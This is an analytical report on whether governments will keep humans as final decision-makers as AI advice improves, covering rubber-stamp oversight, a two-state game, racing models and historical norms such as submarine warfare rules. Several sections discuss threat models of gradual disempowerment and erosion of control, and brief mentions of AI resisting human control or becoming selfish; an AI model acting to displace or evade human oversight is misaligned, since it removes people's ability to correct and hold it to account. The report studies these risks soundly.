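# Will governments keep humans as final decision-makers once AI advice is better?

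## What the norm of human final decision is, and what would count as losing it

Modern governments take advice from civil servants, committees, economic models and, increasingly, AI systems. But a person, such as a minister, judge, commander or president, makes the final decision and answers for it afterwards. This rule, set by law in some places and by custom in others, is the *human-authorship norm*. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes its traditional form as a chain of authority from civil servant to minister to parliament to electorate, with a named minister who answers to parliament and can lose office over a decision.

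The norm developed when every possible decision-maker was human, so nobody had to weigh it against a better alternative. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, raised that comparison in July 2025 at a conference on bank capital rules. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), an audience member asked what kept him up at night, and he described three scenarios. In the first, a hostile actor gets superintelligence before anyone else, and in the second, an AI resists human control. He found the third harder to picture. In it, AI becomes so capable that an American president can do no better than follow the recommendations of a future model he called ChatGPT-7, but cannot really understand them. He said that following the model might be right in each case, but society would still have moved a significant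 part of its decision-making to a system it does not fully understand.

Altman then imagined handing OpenAI itself to the same model and telling it that it was in charge. The president in his earlier question still accepts a recommendation and issues it under his own name, while the company in this example has no human decision-maker left. At another event, transcribed in Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, he asked more mildly when a president or chief executive could no longer do the job without heavy use of AI. A leader can use AI heavily and still make the decisions, but may no longer be making them if they can neither improve on the advice nor follow its reasoning.

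Altman's model for this was chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a human working with a machine played better than either alone, until the machines improved so much that the human partner only made the play worse. Altman put the period of successful partnership at two or three months, but it lasted years. Both stages matter for government. AI advice is *superior* when following it gives better results, by the decision-maker's own goals, than human judgment does. As long as the officeholder can tell which recommendations to reject, leaving the final decision to her does not worsen results and may improve them. Once she cannot, every rejection makes the expected result worse, and a government that keeps the norm gets worse results.

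### A minister with 200 approvals a day

Suppose a minister must approve 200 recommendations a day from an AI system, on licences, grants and deportations, and gives each two minutes, which takes six hours and forty minutes without a break. She has full *formal authorship*, which means that a human signs or announces each decision and bears responsibility for it by name. *Effective authorship* requires that a human understands the options, could choose otherwise, and sometimes does.

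Two minutes is enough time for the minister to read a summary, which the system probably wrote, but not to open the file, telephone an official or find out which options the system discarded. If she examines ten cases properly, at half an hour each, that takes five hours and leaves about thirty seconds for each of the other 190. She has the formal authority to reject the system's advice in all 200 cases, but in practice she can do so in perhaps ten.

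Now suppose that she rejects nothing for a year. That alone proves little, because her record would look the same whether the advice was faultless or she never read it. To find out which, someone has to plant bad recommendations and count how many she catches, or review a sample of her approvals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends audits of the second kind. It also recommends that the reviewer form her own judgment before she sees the machine's, and write down her reasons whether she agrees or disagrees. All of this takes time, which the minister lacks. The same work describes approval of each decision as the strongest but slowest form of control, which decays into rubber-stamping as the volume rises.

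*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites research by Wagner and colleagues on reviewers who lack the context or skills, as well as the time, to judge the individual case, and notes that officials may follow the computer's advice to limit their own responsibility. A minister who wrongly overrules the system faces more criticism in parliament than one who wrongly follows it.

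Ministers have always signed papers that officials drafted and that they barely read, so a minister who relies on AI advice shouldn't be compared with one who reads everything. In the older practice, though, an official usually understood the options, and parliament or a court could ask that official to explain the choice. The decision was effectively made lower down, but still by people. To understand the options, a minister has to know the main alternatives and roughly what she would give up, by her own standards, in choosing each. She doesn't have to understand how the model works internally, just as a president doesn't have to understand reactor physics before ordering a reactor shut.

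British legislators have begun to treat it as a legal problem when a person signs off on a decision without really making it. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote that a human in the loop is by itself "not enough to constitute meaningful human involvement or intervention". Crick (2026), chief scientific adviser at a British ministry but writing in a personal capacity, reads the committee in *Human rights in the loop* as asking for a reviewer with enough information and independence to reach her own view. Drawing on engineering, he adds that she also needs real permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in the time available. He also summarises Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Green concluded that these policies often assign people a task which, on the evidence, they cannot reliably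 perform. More harshly, he charged that such policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then escape accountability for the harm, a charge that *Humanwashing* (2026) takes up.

The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2005) advised that a president who has decided to approve a bill may have a subordinate affix his signature, for example by autopen, a machine that reproduces handwriting. It stressed that it was not suggesting he could delegate the decision itself. The worry about AI advice is the reverse, that a human signs what a machine has decided. This is much harder for a court to detect, because a judgment, unlike a signature, need not leave a mark on paper.

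Engin and colleagues argue that better systems make the minister's position harder, even though they leave fewer errors to catch. They call this the accountability-capability paradox: the better a system performs, the less any human can meaningfully second-guess it, and the stronger the case for deferring to it. They propose a "non-delegable core" of decisions, including those on fundamental rights, coercive force and irreversible harm, in which a human must take part in deciding however good the machine is. Their reason is that someone must be answerable, in the sense that others can punish or remove that person, which no one can do to software. They do not claim that humans judge better. The argument is a good reason to want the norm but a weaker reason to expect governments to keep it. Engin and colleagues also concede that declining to use a capable system fails the public where it would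 materially improve outcomes.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers describe the human's position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information and acts. A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot act until she approves. She is *on the loop* when it acts by itself while she watches and can stop it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses *out of the loop* to mean that the system works without direct human input or intervention.

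Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by her causal role rather than her position. No decision comes out without the contribution of a human in the loop, while a human on the loop can redirect a process that runs by default without her. An established scale of automation puts the two arrangements at adjacent levels, one where the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves and the next where it gives her a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux think the scale hides a difference in kind here. If the minister falls ill, none of the 200 decisions takes effect when her approval is required, but all 200 do when she only has a limited time to veto them.

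A person's position in the loop does not settle who decides. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which most naturally reads as requiring a human to approve each decision before it takes effect. A clerk who clicks "approve" on everything can satisfy that requirement. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Baum and Laux argue that an overseer who is prepared and able to stop the system may protect people better than a gatekeeper who approves decisions without looking at them. This seems right about safety, but the norm requires a human to make every decision, and an overseer who stops the five worst decisions a week still leaves the rest to the machine.

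People can also set the goals and limits in advance without intervening in individual cases. Some writers call this being "in command" or "over the loop". Whether it preserves human authorship of the decisions is contested. Its defenders say that if humans wrote the rules, the decisions made under them are human decisions. Engin and colleagues reject this for their non-delegable core. They argue that nobody can fully specify such decisions beforehand, so when an unforeseen case arises, the people who wrote the rules have not decided it.

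### Four outcomes, and what pushes towards each

The norm could fare in four ways as AI advice improves.

1. It survives in substance. Officeholders sign, and on matters of weight they also understand the options, are able to refuse, and now and then do refuse.
2. It survives in form only. Every decision still carries a human name, but the result would have been the same whoever held the office, because the signature follows the recommendation.
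3. It survives in some domains and goes in others. A state might leave air defence and tax assessment to machines and keep war, pardons and the budget for people.
4. A government openly gives it up. A statute or a public declaration makes the system's output the decision, and no officeholder has to adopt it.

The fourth outcome would be the easiest to see, since a legislature would have to vote for it or a leader announce it. The first two have the same laws, letterheads and press conferences, so to tell them apart an observer has to ask how long officials spend on a case, how often they depart from the advice, whether they catch planted errors, and what happens to the career of someone who disagreed. The meaning of the mixed outcome depends almost entirely on which domains are automated, since it covers both a country that automates parking appeals and one that automates the decision to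 go to war.

Competition, crisis and gradual delegation all weaken the norm. *Competitive pressure* is the loss a government expects if it keeps human decision while a rival does not. Altman told an audience of bankers that one customer feared a bank without AI would cease to exist once a new bank used AI for everything. A crisis cuts the time for deliberation and often brings emergency powers, so handing decisions to a fast system looks prudent. *Gradual delegation* transfers decisions in small steps that nobody presents as giving up control. Engin and colleagues cite Robodebt, an Australian scheme of automated debt notices to welfare recipients, in which the government removed human review bit by bit. Hundreds of thousands of the debts later proved unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. The machine's advice in that case was bad, so a government can evidently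 drift into delegation even when the advice is not superior.

Constitutional and legal rules resist these pressures because a decision made without a human can be challenged, so a government that wants to remove the human has to change the law in public. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes a 2025 Virginia law that bars AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without some "human involvement". Such a weak requirement is much better at preventing governments from openly handing decisions to AI than at preventing officials from approving its recommendations without review. The public can also resist by voting, protesting or refusing to accept a machine's decision. Altman gave an example against his own commercial interest when he told the conference that ChatGPT is a better diagnostician than most doctors, but that he still would not entrust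 his medical fate to it with no human doctor involved. But a government that insists on human decisions may lose ground to a rival that does not, a risk that a patient who insists on a doctor does not face.

### Better by whose measure

Whether a system is "superior" depends on the goals it is measured against, though this report has so far treated superiority as a single property that a system either has or lacks. People agree on the goals much more for some public decisions than for others.

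Missile interception has an agreed measure of success. The incoming missile gets through or it does not, everyone on the defending side wants the same result, the answer arrives within minutes, and engineers can run the contest thousands of times in simulation. A commander who loses to the machine on that measure has little left to argue with. (Even here the measure needs care, since a battery that also fires at airliners could have a perfect score against missiles.)

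A budget as a whole has no such measure, though parts of it do. Officials can compare a revenue forecast with the revenue collected, and an AI system may well forecast more accurately than they do. But whether the next billion should go to hospitals, soldiers or lower taxes depends on what the money is for, which people dispute. A budget's effects also take years to appear, and nobody can observe what a rejected budget would have done. Two finance ministers from opposed parties could consult the same system, receive opposite recommendations, and each find the advice better by her own goals.

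Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, shows how the difference can become hard to see. He imagines a city that buys a single system to coordinate traffic, energy, policing and spending, and later lets it set its own intermediate objectives. Investment drifts towards neighbourhoods that already perform well, and patrols concentrate where earlier patrols recorded the most incidents. No single decision is clearly wrong, and officials go on reviewing the outputs. Santoro separates administrative errors, such as bad data or poor calibration, from political ones, where nobody with a mandate authorised the trade-off between, say, equity and efficiency. Human review at the end of the process may catch administrative errors, but it comes too late for political ones because the system's weights already set the trade-off. The city is hypothetical, so the example shows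 that this can happen but not how often.

Some human chose those weights, perhaps an engineer at the supplier or an analyst in the procurement office. The norm still fails, because it requires a human *officeholder*, someone the public can remove. The loss is smaller where there is an agreed measure of success, so that officials can write the goal down completely and check the results against it. The claim that whoever sets the rules also makes the decisions is then fairly strong, and interception under rules that a defence minister approved is arguably still her decision. The claim is weak for a budget, because choosing the goal is most of the decision. Agreed measures also make it hard to deny that the AI is better, so governments will probably give up the final decision first in the domains where the decisions would remain most nearly their own. This could prove wrong if officials come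 to treat a system's record on measurable tasks as a reason to trust it on the others.

No government has yet had AI advice that visibly beats human judgment on major matters of state while a rival already follows such advice and an officeholder still has to sign off on decisions. Any forecast must therefore rely on evidence that only partly matches this case. Theory can identify a mechanism but not how fast it would work. Historical cases have real stakes but involve other technologies and norms. Experiments isolate the effect of advice, but on people who will not lose a war or an election if they get it wrong. Surveys record what people expect to tolerate, which may differ from what they will accept in practice. Armed forces and firms face the most similar pressure, but they have clearer measures of success than a cabinet does, so they probably yield to AI advice faster than a finance ministry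 would.

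## Arguments that competition will push humans out, and the replies

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that governments could lose the human-authorship norm even if none of them wanted to drop it and no AI system tried to seize power. Its argument has six steps.

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
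2. Two things keep them in line. People act on them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems also need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials in order to run at all.
3. If AI does that work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a company that grows rich on AI can use the money to change the law.
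6. If enough of them drift at once, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and they may have no way back.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which is hard to check because no modern state has ever run without its people's labour. The closest thing to a test is the *rentier state*, a country that lives on oil revenue or similar income. Its government depends less on its citizens and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same to happen gradually in a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits.

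### Why firms and states would hand decisions over

Market competition is the main pressure on firms. Once AI systems choose investments and suppliers faster and better than managers do, a company that insists on strict human oversight falls behind competitors that do not. Cost also favors AI. A human expert takes years to train, while a firm can copy a trained system for the price of the computing power. Employers also face wage rules and payroll taxes that have few equivalents for software. Finally, firms stop training people for work that they expect AI to take over. This matters most for effective authorship, because people who could judge the AI's advice become scarce even before AI has replaced anyone.

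Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons for states to rely on AI instead of humans. A government that relies on humans for defence, economic development or regulation may lose power to one that relies on AI. Automated administration is cheaper and quicker. And software, as long as the ruler controls it, does not take bribes, build a personal following or refuse an order on principle. They describe the result as a democracy that keeps its procedures, with politicians still formally making the laws. But the politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the law already is, so they mostly no longer determine the content themselves.

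Kulveit and colleagues recommend that legislatures require human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect such rules to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more people lose by following a rule, the more reason they have to get round it. If only some countries adopt the rules, the strongest economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. The rules therefore depend on international coordination, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence.

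*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, reaches a similar conclusion in a short passage on the "erosion of control". In its scenario, AI first writes emails, then runs departments and supply chains, and with each gain in speed people need more AI to keep up. Eventually nobody can remove the systems without risking collapse, and the people who once did the work have lost the skill. Governments can't give up automated defence because their armed forces would be outmatched. No single step looks like a surrender, which makes this a case of gradual delegation. The passage gives a reason why the process would be hard to reverse, but it has no data on how fast any of it happens, and it only asserts its central claim, that those who refuse to rely on AI will fall behind.

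Better AI advice creates an uncomfortable choice even without competition. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a catch-22 in which people either assert their own agency and get worse outcomes or submit to the better system. They may not face that choice for some time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI agents acting alone. That would match the partnership stage in Altman's chess example, and the officials who lose out would be those who refuse AI help.

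### Selection among states

There are older arguments for why restraint by individual governments might not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues summarise a 2015 article by the political scientist Allan Dafoe on how far technology determines what societies do. In his account, everyone may be free to make uncompetitive choices locally and for a time, but economic and military competition still constrains the outcome at the largest scale. A ministry could keep its human reviewers for years without refuting him, because his claim is about which kinds of state end up with most of the wealth and weapons. MacInnes and co-authors, whom Kulveit and colleagues also cite, wrote in 2024 that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people.

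Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies Darwin's theory to competing AI systems and the organisations that use them. Selection needs variation, some way for traits to persist, and differences in success, and he thinks all three are present. In his explicitly hypothetical story, AI systems get bank accounts, then the power to hire and fire, and eventually control of the strategic decisions that chief executives and politicians now make. Human overseers check the outputs carefully at first, but their employers remove them, citing efficiency, after months or years in which they have had nothing to correct. As with the minister's year without a rejection, that record can't show whether anyone was really reviewing.

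Hendrycks also argues that selection will make AI systems selfish. But the human-authorship norm could disappear even if every system faithfully did what its owner asked.

The political theorist Samuel Bagg gives a reason to be careful with such arguments. He thinks some Darwinian account of society is quite likely true, but denies that social scientists must therefore make large changes in how they work. Selection explains most where there are many competitors and the losers vanish quickly, which describes restaurants much better than states. There are only about 200 states and they rarely disappear, so selection among them has to work mainly through imitation and fear, with cabinets copying rivals that do better or that they expect to do better. The pressure is therefore strongest where results are visible, which is far more true of interception rates than of the quality of a budget.

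### A game between two states

A simple game shows when fear of a rival is enough to make a state hand decisions over to AI. Two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to keep human decision-makers or hand over to AI. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second. The letter *c* is the expected loss from handing over, which comes from errors that no human reviewed and from reduced legitimacy.

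| | B keeps human decision | B hands over |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human decision | 3, 3 | 0, 4 − c |
| A hands over | 4 − c, 0 | 2 − c, 2 − c |

If B keeps human decision-makers, A gets 3 by keeping them too and 4 − c by handing decisions to AI, so A hands over when c is below 1. If B hands over, A gets 0 by keeping humans and 2 − c by handing over, so A hands over when c is below 2. The three ranges to consider are therefore c below 1, c between 1 and 2, and c above 2.

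When c is below 1, each side does better by handing over, whatever the other does. Both therefore hand over and get 2 − c each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each would have got 3 if neither had handed over. When c is above 2, keeping human decision-makers is better whatever the rival does, so competition does not threaten the norm.

When c is between 1 and 2, each state's best choice is to do what the other does. "All keep" is stable because a state that hands over alone drops from 3 to 4 − c, and "all hand over" is stable because a state that returns to human decision alone drops from 2 − c to 0. Which of the two happens depends on trust. If A believes that B will keep human decision with probability p, keeping earns A an average of 3p and handing over earns 2p + 2 − c, so A should keep when p is at least 2 − c. That threshold is 20 per cent when c is 1.8 and 80 per cent when c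 is 1.2.

Better advice lowers c because it contains fewer errors, but it need not lower the part of c that comes from lost legitimacy, since people may resent a machine's decision however good it is. Suppose errors account for 1.2 of c and lost legitimacy for 0.6, for a total of 1.8. If the error part halves, c falls to 1.2, and the two states can still both keep humans as decision-makers, but only if they trust each other a lot. If it halves again, c falls to 0.9 and both states hand decisions to AI. Each then gets 1.1 instead of 3, so better advice has left both worse off.

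The two lower ranges of c call for different agreements. When c is between 1 and 2, each state needs only *assurance* that the other is keeping the agreement, because neither then wants to break it. Inspections, joint statements or a habit of openness may be enough. When c is below 1, the states need *enforcement*, because each gains by cheating even if the other is honest. With c at 0.4, a state that hands over alone gets 3.6 instead of the 3 it would get by keeping the agreement, so the expected penalty has to exceed 0.6. If inspectors catch one cheat in three, the penalty has to exceed 1.8.

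Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a voluntary halt to AI development would fail without verification, because each side would carry on for fear that the other was working in secret. An agreement to keep humans as final decision-makers would be even harder to verify. Inspectors can look for a data centre, but they can't easily tell whether the general who signed an order understood it.

The 2 is the most questionable payoff. It makes mutual handing over worse than mutual restraint even when c is zero, so it assumes that AI advice mostly helps one state at the other's expense. That is plausible for war and for some trade disputes. But if both states use AI to run better hospitals, each might get 4 − c, and both would gain by handing over if c were below 1. Competition would then not trap them in a worse outcome, though the argument about who is answerable would remain.

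### What racing does to caution

The game treats human decision as all or nothing. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), competitors instead choose how much caution to give up. The paper models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e is *enmity*, which runs from 0, for a team that doesn't care who wins, to 1, for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

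Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team's expected gain is εse/µ. The reduction also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, every team chooses full safety.

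When µ, which sets how much skill counts, is 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. With two teams, halving enmity cuts the risk to zero. So does doubling µ, because skill then counts for so much that cutting corners gains too little. In this model, racing undermines caution when rivals are hostile, numerous and able to win by taking risks, but it can leave caution intact when they win mainly through skill.

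In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more information about capabilities usually raises the risk. For two teams with maximum enmity and µ at 2, the risk is zero when nobody knows any capabilities, 33 per cent when each team knows its own, and about 42 per cent when everyone knows everyone's. This is compatible with the need for inspections in the game above, because inspectors would report whether a rival is keeping its promise, not how capable it is. A government might therefore do well to open its decision procedures to a rival but keep quiet about how good its AI is.

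The model fits governments only loosely if s stands for the thoroughness of human review. It has one race and one winner, but states keep making decisions for decades and can restore human review after a scare. A disaster in the model also hurts every team equally, whereas in the two-state game each state suffers only from its own errors. That game therefore understates the harm of handing decisions to AI if one state's unreviewed mistake could start a war.

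### What a signature costs

Competition gives a government little reason to remove humans as the formal decision-makers, except where the whole decision has to be made in seconds. When a decision takes weeks to prepare, a minister's ten-second signature adds almost no delay. It gives rivals no advantage and keeps somebody answerable.

This reply preserves the norm in form but not in substance, because real review takes time. Keeping the form may even make the substance easier to lose. Suppose that c is 1.1 in the game, so two states that trust each other can both hold back. One of them now follows its system in everything but has a minister sign each decision. If the signature wins back 0.3 in legitimacy and loses 0.1 through delay, c falls to 0.9, and following the machine becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. The numbers are invented, but it seems right that a signature that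 reassures the public reduces what a state loses by letting the machine decide.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes where this could end, with people keeping their votes and formal authority while actual power moves to automated processes that don't depend on their participation. The proposed mechanism is that each time institutions bypass human judgment, they become worse at exercising it, until people lack the expertise and standing to contest a decision.

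*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that dependence does not have to end in disempowerment, and that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and the authority itself. Disempowerment is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to restore their influence. *Who's in Charge?* similarly treats deference as harmless in itself and examines whether it distorts a person's values or picture of reality. A finance minister who accepts every forecast still has some control if she could change the supplier or the target next year.

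The strength of this reply depends on whether officials could really take back control. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that lost skills and entangled infrastructure could make that difficult. A government can test this by having a ministry switch its system off for a week each year and let its staff run the work. The ministry would then find out how hard it is to take back control before it needed to.

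### Rulers who want to stay in charge

Rulers want to keep their jobs as well as see their state win, but theories of competition tend to treat the state as a single player that wants to win. A president or party leader who hands the final decision to a system she can't check gives up power she spent her life acquiring. She also can't be sure that a supplier, a foreign intelligence service or the system itself isn't steering the advice. The cost of handing over may therefore be far above 2 for her even when it is below 1 for the country.

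The same self-interest gives a ruler a reason to replace the officials beneath her, since generals can plot, ministers can build factions and judges can rule against the government. Kulveit and colleagues say that one attraction of AI for a state is that it has no independent power base, provided someone successfully controls it. They also note that human security forces can refuse orders, which has always limited what governments dare to do. A ruler could therefore replace thousands of human decision-makers with software to make her own decisions count for more, and the human-authorship norm would then survive only in her office.

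An elected leader can also follow the AI's advice and keep the credit. She stays in office, and if the advice turns out badly, she can say that any prudent person would have taken it. Fear of losing power gives her a strong reason to oppose openly transferring authority to AI, but only a weak reason to examine the AI's advice before following it.

Rivalry could also overcome the fear. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who set the acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million. They are writing about fully automated AI research, where the prize is much larger than better policy advice, so we can't assume the figure applies to a cabinet deciding whether to follow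 AI advice. If they are right, though, rulers are probably least cautious in the contests they most fear losing.

### Slow decisions and unreliable systems

In many public decisions, a state has no fast rival. If one country takes six months to revise its school curriculum and its neighbour takes six days, the delay does not expose the slower country to attack. In such cases a state's payoff depends only on its own choice. It gets 3 if humans decide and 4 − c if it hands over, so handing over is still better only when c is below 1. But the state no longer fears being left with 0, so it hands over only when it expects to do better.

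Kulveit and colleagues' argument from administrative efficiency applies even without foreign rivals, since a government short of money has its own reasons to replace officials with cheaper software. But a government acting to save money can take its time, run trials, and stop if they go badly. Humans will probably keep effective authorship longer in slow-moving domains, especially where people disagree about what counts as a good result.

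The unreliability of current systems also protects the norm, because the first government to hand over decisions suffers from the errors while the others watch. This makes c high in the game. But this reply only gives a reason for delay, and it weakens as the advice improves.

Governments may also misjudge c. If a system makes one ruinous error in every 1,000 important decisions, and a ministry takes 200 such decisions a year, the chance of no ruinous error is 82 per cent in the first year and 67 per cent over the first two. Most early adopters would look like successes to a neighbour deciding whether to copy them, and failures would protect the norm only if they came before that decision. By then, Hendrycks's employers would already be dismissing the reviewers.

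### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, offers the most direct critique of the gradual disempowerment argument. He accepts that it improves on stories of a sudden AI takeover by including economics and politics. But he objects that in its feedback loops, each loss of influence causes another and nobody organises against it. He thinks this treats technology as determining history and people as passive, when people responded to past upheavals with unions, parties, riots and regulation. In his view, people decide whether to use what technology makes possible.

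Jedlička is right that *Gradual Disempowerment* has little to say about organised opposition. Its main answer is that a state with AI surveillance and automated police could predict unrest and shut it down. This assumes the state has already automated most of its security forces. Resistance could work before then, and he sees early signs of it in strikes over AI in the creative industries. The workers who stand to lose are often highly skilled and may organise better than earlier workers did.

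Jedlička's historical cases are less encouraging. The Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and agricultural labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, but he grants that the direct effect was often short-lived. These people were also defending their wages. Mass protests seem less likely when a minister approves licences without reading them, because that harm has no obvious victim until something goes wrong.

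Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union and China each restraining AI in ways that the United States does not. This counts against a uniform worldwide shift away from human decision-makers, but it doesn't refute the selection argument, because competition can only select among countries that differ. Selection depends on whether the countries that hold back lose anything that they or their rivals can see.

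### When delegation would be justified

The arguments so far predict what governments will do under pressure. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, asks when governments should delegate decisions to AI. He focuses on using AI to help regulate AI and takes as his model administrative law, the rules under which legislatures delegate power to expert agencies. Legislators have long had to learn how to supervise agencies that know more than they do and may drift from the purpose they were given.

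Caputo takes several conditions from American practice. The legislature must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must say so explicitly if it means to delegate a question of major importance. Some matters, perhaps including the military use of autonomous AI, may have to stay with humans or under their close instruction. The agency must give its true reasons, not a justification made up afterwards, and must consider the whole record of evidence. A court can check this even if it can't judge whether the decision was correct. The people affected by a decision must get a chance to comment first. Caputo would let AI do the research for some decisions, such as how dangerous an AI system may become before its developer must test it fully, but suggests that an accountable human might still need to accept or reject the result.

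This approach would probably take most of the signatures away from the minister with 200 approvals a day. She would set the principle, publish it, hear objections, and decide only the few cases that change policy. She would no longer be the formal author of each decision, but she would really write the rules. That trade seems good for licences but poor for deportations. The approach could also lower the legitimacy part of c, so a well-designed delegation law might speed up the transfer it regulates.

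American courts have also shown that institutions can take back authority they have delegated. In 1984 the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies' interpretations of the statutes they administer. In 2024 it withdrew that instruction on the ground, as Caputo puts it, that agencies had too much autonomy and too little oversight. The courts could take this authority back because judges could still interpret statutes themselves.

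Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of legitimate authority assume that those who govern and those who are governed think in roughly comparable ways. He tests this assumption on six requirements: legitimacy, accountability, the possibility of correction, freedom from arbitrary power, limits on scope, and resilience when something fails. He imagines a superintelligent system with a limited constitutional role, which human institutions can override and must periodically reauthorise. Even if the system sincerely tries to do its job, he finds structural failures on four of the six requirements. Better design might fix the failures on scope and resilience. He thinks political theory has no answer yet to the other two, because citizens couldn't follow the system's reasons or effectively contest its power.

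A central bank's reasoning may be opaque, but legislators can still question its governor, compare inflation with the target and appoint someone else. If one check is weak, the others still work. But Rost argues that these checks would all fail together for an AI system far more capable than its overseers, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the system's performance for themselves.

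He draws the same lesson from *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial risk score in sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. That limit works while a judge can form her own view of the defendant. Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting an AI system's reasoning will give people more insight into it than they have into human officials. Rost replies, in effect, that full access to the reasoning doesn't help if people can't follow it.

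Rost's conclusion covers an extreme case that most AI advice to governments will not reach for some time, and he gives no sharp threshold for when a gap in ability becomes too wide. He also considers only a single system and allows that several with different objectives might check one another. A cabinet could then compare their recommendations, as it now compares those of rival economists, but it would still have to decide which system to believe when they disagreed.

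## What happened to earlier norms and earlier handovers of decisions

Two kinds of historical case resemble the choice a government would face if AI gave better advice than people. In wartime, states have had to decide whether to keep obeying a rule of restraint when breaking it promised an advantage. These cases test the claim that competition weakens rules that put those who follow them at a disadvantage. In peacetime, elected politicians have sometimes given away a power because they expected someone else to use it better, which shows what they insist on keeping when no enemy is putting pressure on them.

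### Merchant ships and submarines

Under the older law of naval war, a warship could stop a merchant ship and search it for war supplies, but could sink it only after getting the people on board to safety. A submarine could hardly do this, because it had a small crew and no room for passengers, it was very vulnerable on the surface, and its great advantage was surprise. Once Britain armed its merchant ships in the First World War, a submarine that surfaced to give a warning could lose the resulting fight.

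Germany at first limited its submarine attacks, largely for fear of the United States, but lifted the limits early in 1917. According to the *WW1 Unrestricted Submarine Warfare Reader 2026* (2026), its leaders knew that the United States might well enter the war, but they had navy estimates that the campaign would force Britain out of it. In a memorandum published by the Naval History and Heritage Command, Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff forecast that submarines would sink 600,000 tons of shipping a month and that Britain would ask for peace within five months. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, feared the American reaction but gave way. Mental Floss' *WWI Centennial Germany's Fateful Gamble* notes that the tonnage forecast proved very accurate, but the assumptions behind it were wrong. Britain organised convoys and fought on, and the United States declared war in April.

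Of the wartime cases, this one comes closest to a leader facing expert advice that he cannot match. Holtzendorff's shipping figures were good, but he was wrong about how other governments would behave. The figures lent authority to a prediction about British politics that they did not support.

After the war, governments restored the rule in the London Naval Treaty of 1930, and the London Protocol of 1936 carried it forward without a time limit. The text, which *Submarine and Place of Safety* reproduces, forbade submarines and surface ships to sink a merchant vessel before putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the vessel persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if land or another ship was near. The rule was precise and widely accepted, and the Swedish legal site lagen.nu lists 53 parties to the protocol.

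The United States, which had gone to war in 1917 over unrestricted submarine attacks, ordered them itself within hours of Pearl Harbor. At 5:52 p.m. on 7 December 1941 Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, told his forces to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". Holwitt (2009), in *Execute Against Japan*, shows that the navy had planned this whatever Japan did, so it was not a reprisal. According to HistoryNet's review of the book, a war plan in December 1940 let fleet commanders bar merchant ships from "strategical areas" and capture any that entered, but not sink them. In February 1941 Stark told the commander of the Asiatic Fleet to assume that Japan's military controlled all shipping in those areas. By September Stark and his chief planner had decided to drop the restrictions as soon as war began. Nobody repealed the treaty, but the planners widened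 the category of military shipping until the rule protected almost nothing. Gradual delegation to AI can erode the norm of human decision-making in the same way.

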